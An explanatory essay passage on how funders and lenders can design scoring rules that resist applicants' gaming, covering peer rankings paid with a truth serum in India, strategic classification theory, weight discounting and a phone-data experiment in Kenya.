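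To discourage dishonest answers, the researchers paid participants for truthful ones, and someone who reported honestly earned about $1.70 on average. Nobody knew the truth on the day of the survey, so the researchers set the payments with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a formula described in the study's *Online Appendix* (2021). Formulas of this kind compare each person's answers with other people's. Participants give their own opinion and predict what the others will say, and they earn most on average by doing both honestly, as long as the others are honest too.

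With a grant at stake, the payments more than doubled accuracy. This more than reversed a loss of a third, so the payments probably did more than discourage favouritism. J-PAL reports that they also doubled accuracy when nothing was at stake, which suggests that paid participants thought harder. The researchers' own account, *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (VoxDev, 2019), adds that payment almost eliminated the bias towards friends and family.

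Letting group members see one another's rankings afterwards was a less reliable defence. It doubled accuracy when no grant was at stake but had little effect when one was, possibly because relatives could then see who had failed to help them.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings. They found a minor coding error that changed the estimates in one important table but not the overall conclusions.

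J-PAL estimates that collecting and paying for rankings costs about $0.70 per loan, which is tiny compared with the gains. But the payment formula may reward a whole group for agreeing to favour one member, because their answers will match. A one-off experiment would not expose this weakness. Neighbours who expected a new round of grants every year would have time to make such agreements.

A venture fund would also have trouble finding judges, since its applicants mostly don't know each other, and those who do may be rivals. An accelerator would have less trouble, because its founders work alongside one another for months. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) are studying a similar approach in Ghana in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, and early evidence suggests that networking within a support programme generates useful information about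 peers.

### The jury and the contestant

The payments in Amravati worked partly by making dishonest answers expensive. A funder that can't make gaming the score more expensive has to change how it uses the score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players. The Jury chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant learns about the rule and may then spend money or effort altering some features to win acceptance. The Jury wants to classify Contestants by the features they had before altering them.

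Suppose a fund wants to accept everyone whose honest score is at least 60. An applicant gains ten units from being accepted and loses one unit for each point they fake. If the fund sets the cut-off at 60, applicants with honest scores between 50 and 60 will fake their way in. If it sets the cut-off at 70, only people with an honest score of at least 60 will find it worth reaching, so the fund accepts the applicants it wanted. But those between 60 and 70 now have to cheat to get in, and the ones near 60 lose almost as much by faking as they gain from being accepted.

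This solution works only if faking a point is equally hard for every applicant. If some applicants can fake a point for half a unit, they will reach 70 from an honest score of 50, and no single cut-off will separate them from honest applicants who score 70.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", meaning roughly that the cost of a change is the value of the finishing point minus the value of the starting point. With arbitrary costs, the problem can be extremely hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments wouldn't improve. But this result concerns the worst case, and a fund with a short list of features can usually find a good rule by trial and error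 on a computer.

### Why a lower weight can predict better

A fund can also protect itself by giving less weight to a feature that applicants can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the best weight is lower than the one a fund would reach by repeatedly refitting its model to new data.

Suppose a fund predicts true value from one feature, such as the length of a startup's waiting list. Before anyone games it, the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and matches true value perfectly. Half the founders can't inflate it. The other half inflate it by 2β, where β is the weight the fund gives it, because a larger weight makes inflation more rewarding. The fund can subtract the average inflation from every score, but it can't tell who inflated. Its average squared error is then

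(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the information the fund loses by using a low weight, and the second is the error that gaming causes.

| How the fund chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits old data that nobody had gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits to new data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses in advance, allowing for the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

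A weight of 1 fits the old data perfectly, but once founders respond, it predicts no better than ignoring the feature. If the fund refits its model, the weight drops to 0.50. Founders then inflate the feature less, so the next refit raises the weight to 0.80, and the one after that lowers it to 0.61. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, which best fits the data founders produce in response to it. Each refit takes founders' behaviour as given, so it ignores that a lower weight would reduce gaming.

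The fund has to commit to the weight of 0.59 in advance, because it will be tempted to switch once the applications arrive. The data it receives at that weight would justify a weight of 0.74, and switching then would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. But founders who expected the switch would inflate their waiting lists more. An outside analyst who looked only at the data would correctly conclude that the fund was not making full use of it.

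The discount should be much smaller for features that are hard to fake. If the same half of founders could inflate the feature by only 0.2β, the best weight would be 0.98.

In this example founders benefit in proportion to their score, whereas founders who apply to the fund, which has a fixed number of places, benefit only if they rank in the top ten. If the fund ranked founders by waiting list alone, any positive weight would produce the same ranking and the same temptation to inflate the list. Lowering the weight helps only if the fund can rely instead on other features that are harder to manipulate.

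### Paying Kenyans to look rich to an algorithm

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) applied this theory in Nairobi in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, an earlier version of which was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made, but not what they said. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people according to what an algorithm predicted about them. One week, for example, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone whose phone use looked like a high earner's.

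The researchers first needed to know how people used their phones when they had nothing to gain by changing, so in some weeks they paid everyone the same amount whatever they did. In other weeks they paid participants for changing a single behaviour, and chose both the behaviour and the amount at random. One person might earn 12 shillings for every incoming call, and another might lose three for every call received during working hours.

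People's responses to these payments show how hard each behaviour is to change. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a reward of b for each action leads to a change of b/c, where a higher c means the behaviour is harder to change. The researchers can therefore calculate c from the reward and the observed change. With rewards in US cents, c was 0.035 for sent texts, so a reward of one cent per text leads to about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, c was 0.48, so one cent per call leads to about two extra calls a week. Incoming messages were slightly harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts.

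People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. As in the waiting-list example, the harm comes from these differences.

The researchers then compared two kinds of rule. The standard one used LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops the least useful features. It chose weights as if people would go on behaving naturally. The robust rule chose an intercept α and weights β to minimise the average of

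(y − α − β × (x + β/c))²,

where y is the payment a person's true characteristics call for and x is the person's natural behaviour. The term β/c is the change the rule itself will cause, and it varies between people. With several features, the rule adds up the weighted behaviours. The table shows the weights, in cents per action, for guessing income.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Standard weight | Robust weight |
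|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but removed almost three-quarters of the weight on sent texts. That cuts the expected effect of gaming texts by more than nine-tenths, because the effect depends on the square of the weight. A lower weight gives people less reason to change their behaviour and also makes each change count for less.

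### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to a rule and randomly decided whether to disclose it. Those who didn't see the rule knew only what the algorithm was meant to predict. The others received the rule in plain words, along with a calculator that showed how their payment would change. One rule in the study's 2026 online appendix paid 200 shillings, minus one for every ten texts sent and another for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus five for every ten calls made.

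The next table combines income with the other characteristics that the algorithms guessed, such as intelligence and marital status. It shows the typical gap (the root mean squared error, in dollars) between what people were paid and what they should have been paid given their true characteristics. For comparison, the average payment under disclosed rules was between $3.50 and $4.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
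|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed instead, the error was only 9% higher than that of the undisclosed standard rule. The robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's when both were disclosed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance.

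The final versions of the robust rules would probably have improved the result slightly. Björkegren and colleagues had to deploy early versions before they had finished estimating the costs, and these contained a small programming error. They calculated that the typical rule they deployed still achieved 90% of the possible improvement.

The experiment is less informative about how well phone data can classify people. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so even the best rule had an error about 1% lower than paying everyone the same. The researchers' model of gaming also overestimated the standard rules' error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules ($4.02) was close.

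On these figures, hiding the rule worked well. The standard rule was then nearly as accurate as the robust one, because people didn't know what to change. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. People trying to look rich without seeing the rule often seem to have changed their behaviour in the opposite direction.

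But each challenge lasted only a week, and the prize was about $10. A determined applicant can experiment for longer. Björkegren and colleagues recount a case from 2015 in which a fraudster spent several months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rules and took $30,000 in one day. A hidden rule can therefore appear to work until someone discovers it. Secrecy may also conflict with European data-protection rules, which require organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

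A fund that prefers to keep its scoring rule secret can use a robust rule to limit the harm from a leak. In weeks without rewards, the robust rule was about $0.08 less accurate than the standard rule, but after disclosure it was $0.51 more accurate. Even if nobody gamed a hidden rule, the robust rule would have the lower expected error whenever the chance of a leak exceeded about 13%.

Secrecy has another drawback that the experiment didn't measure, because nobody in it had inside information. If a venture fund keeps its rule secret, founders who know its staff or have applied before will still have some idea of which features it rewards. They can inflate those features while others can't, which makes the score less accurate. Publishing the rule would increase gaming overall but might spread it more evenly among applicants.

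### Estimating the cost of faking a feature

Few funds could run randomised experiments on their applicants for months. The usual alternative is to retrain the model on recent data, but this has the problem seen in the waiting-list example. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with their Kenyan data, the results approached those of the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, the results eventually became worse than without any retraining. Dropping every easily manipulated feature is simpler, but it can discard useful information, because some of the most predictive features, such as a phone's average battery level, were also among the easier ones to change.

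A cheaper way to estimate the costs of gaming is to ask people. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff at the Nairobi research centre, how Kenyans would respond to payments for changing various behaviours. The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of the income rule, robust weights based on these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did. Weights based on the guesses made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence.

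This suggests that rough estimates of how hard each feature is to fake can be good enough for a fund. Some fakes, such as fake GitHub stars, have a market price. For other features, the fund could ask a few founders how they would fake each one and how long it would take.

### When applicants really improve

The theory so far treats every change an applicant makes as a distortion. This is reasonable for phone use, since sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income. But a student who studies hard to pass an exam also learns something. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study acknowledges that its model leaves out responses like this.

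The waiting-list example shows how much the omission can matter. Suppose a share k of every increase in the feature is a real increase in true value. The fund's average squared error in predicting founders' true value after they respond is then

(1 − β)² + β²(k − β)².

If k is zero, the best weight is 0.59, as before. It rises to 0.78 if half of each increase is real, and to 1 if all of it is. In that last case, the fund has no reason to discount the feature, however easily founders can change it.

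If founders respond to a criterion by improving their companies, a charitable funder could reasonably give that criterion more weight than accurate prediction alone would justify. Some of the improvement happens at companies the funder never funds, and it might benefit from that, though an investor wouldn't.

Rewarding a single feature can encourage both kinds of response. Suppose a fund rewards founders who have interviewed 30 potential customers. Some will do the interviews and learn that nobody wants the product, which is useful to them and to the fund. Others will ask a language model to invent 30 transcripts. If the fund asks for the customers' phone numbers and calls a few, doing the interviews may become the easiest way to score well.

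*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) argues for publishing the selection rule, based on the distinction between features that cause good results and features that are only correlated with them. In its model, strong applicants can improve the causal features more easily than weak ones can. Publishing the rule makes the correlated features less useful for telling applicants apart, so applicants have to compete harder on the causal features, where the strong ones have an advantage. Disclosure can therefore help the chooser even if it doesn't reduce gaming. The argument fails if weak applicants can fake the causal features just as easily.

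Gaming can itself be informative if good applicants find it easier. Björkegren and colleagues note that their method can give a manipulable feature more weight in that case. For example, a founder who fills a waiting list within a week, even to impress the fund, needs some skill at finding customers unless they buy the names. The fund would therefore need to check how founders usually fill their lists.

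A fund that isn't sure whether a feature causes success could adapt the Kenyan design. It could offer a random half of a group of early-stage founders a small reward for raising the feature, then follow both halves for a year or two. If the rewarded founders raise the feature but their companies do no better than the others, the fund should treat the increase as gaming and give the feature less weight. Any improvement may be small, though, so the fund would need a large group of founders to detect it.
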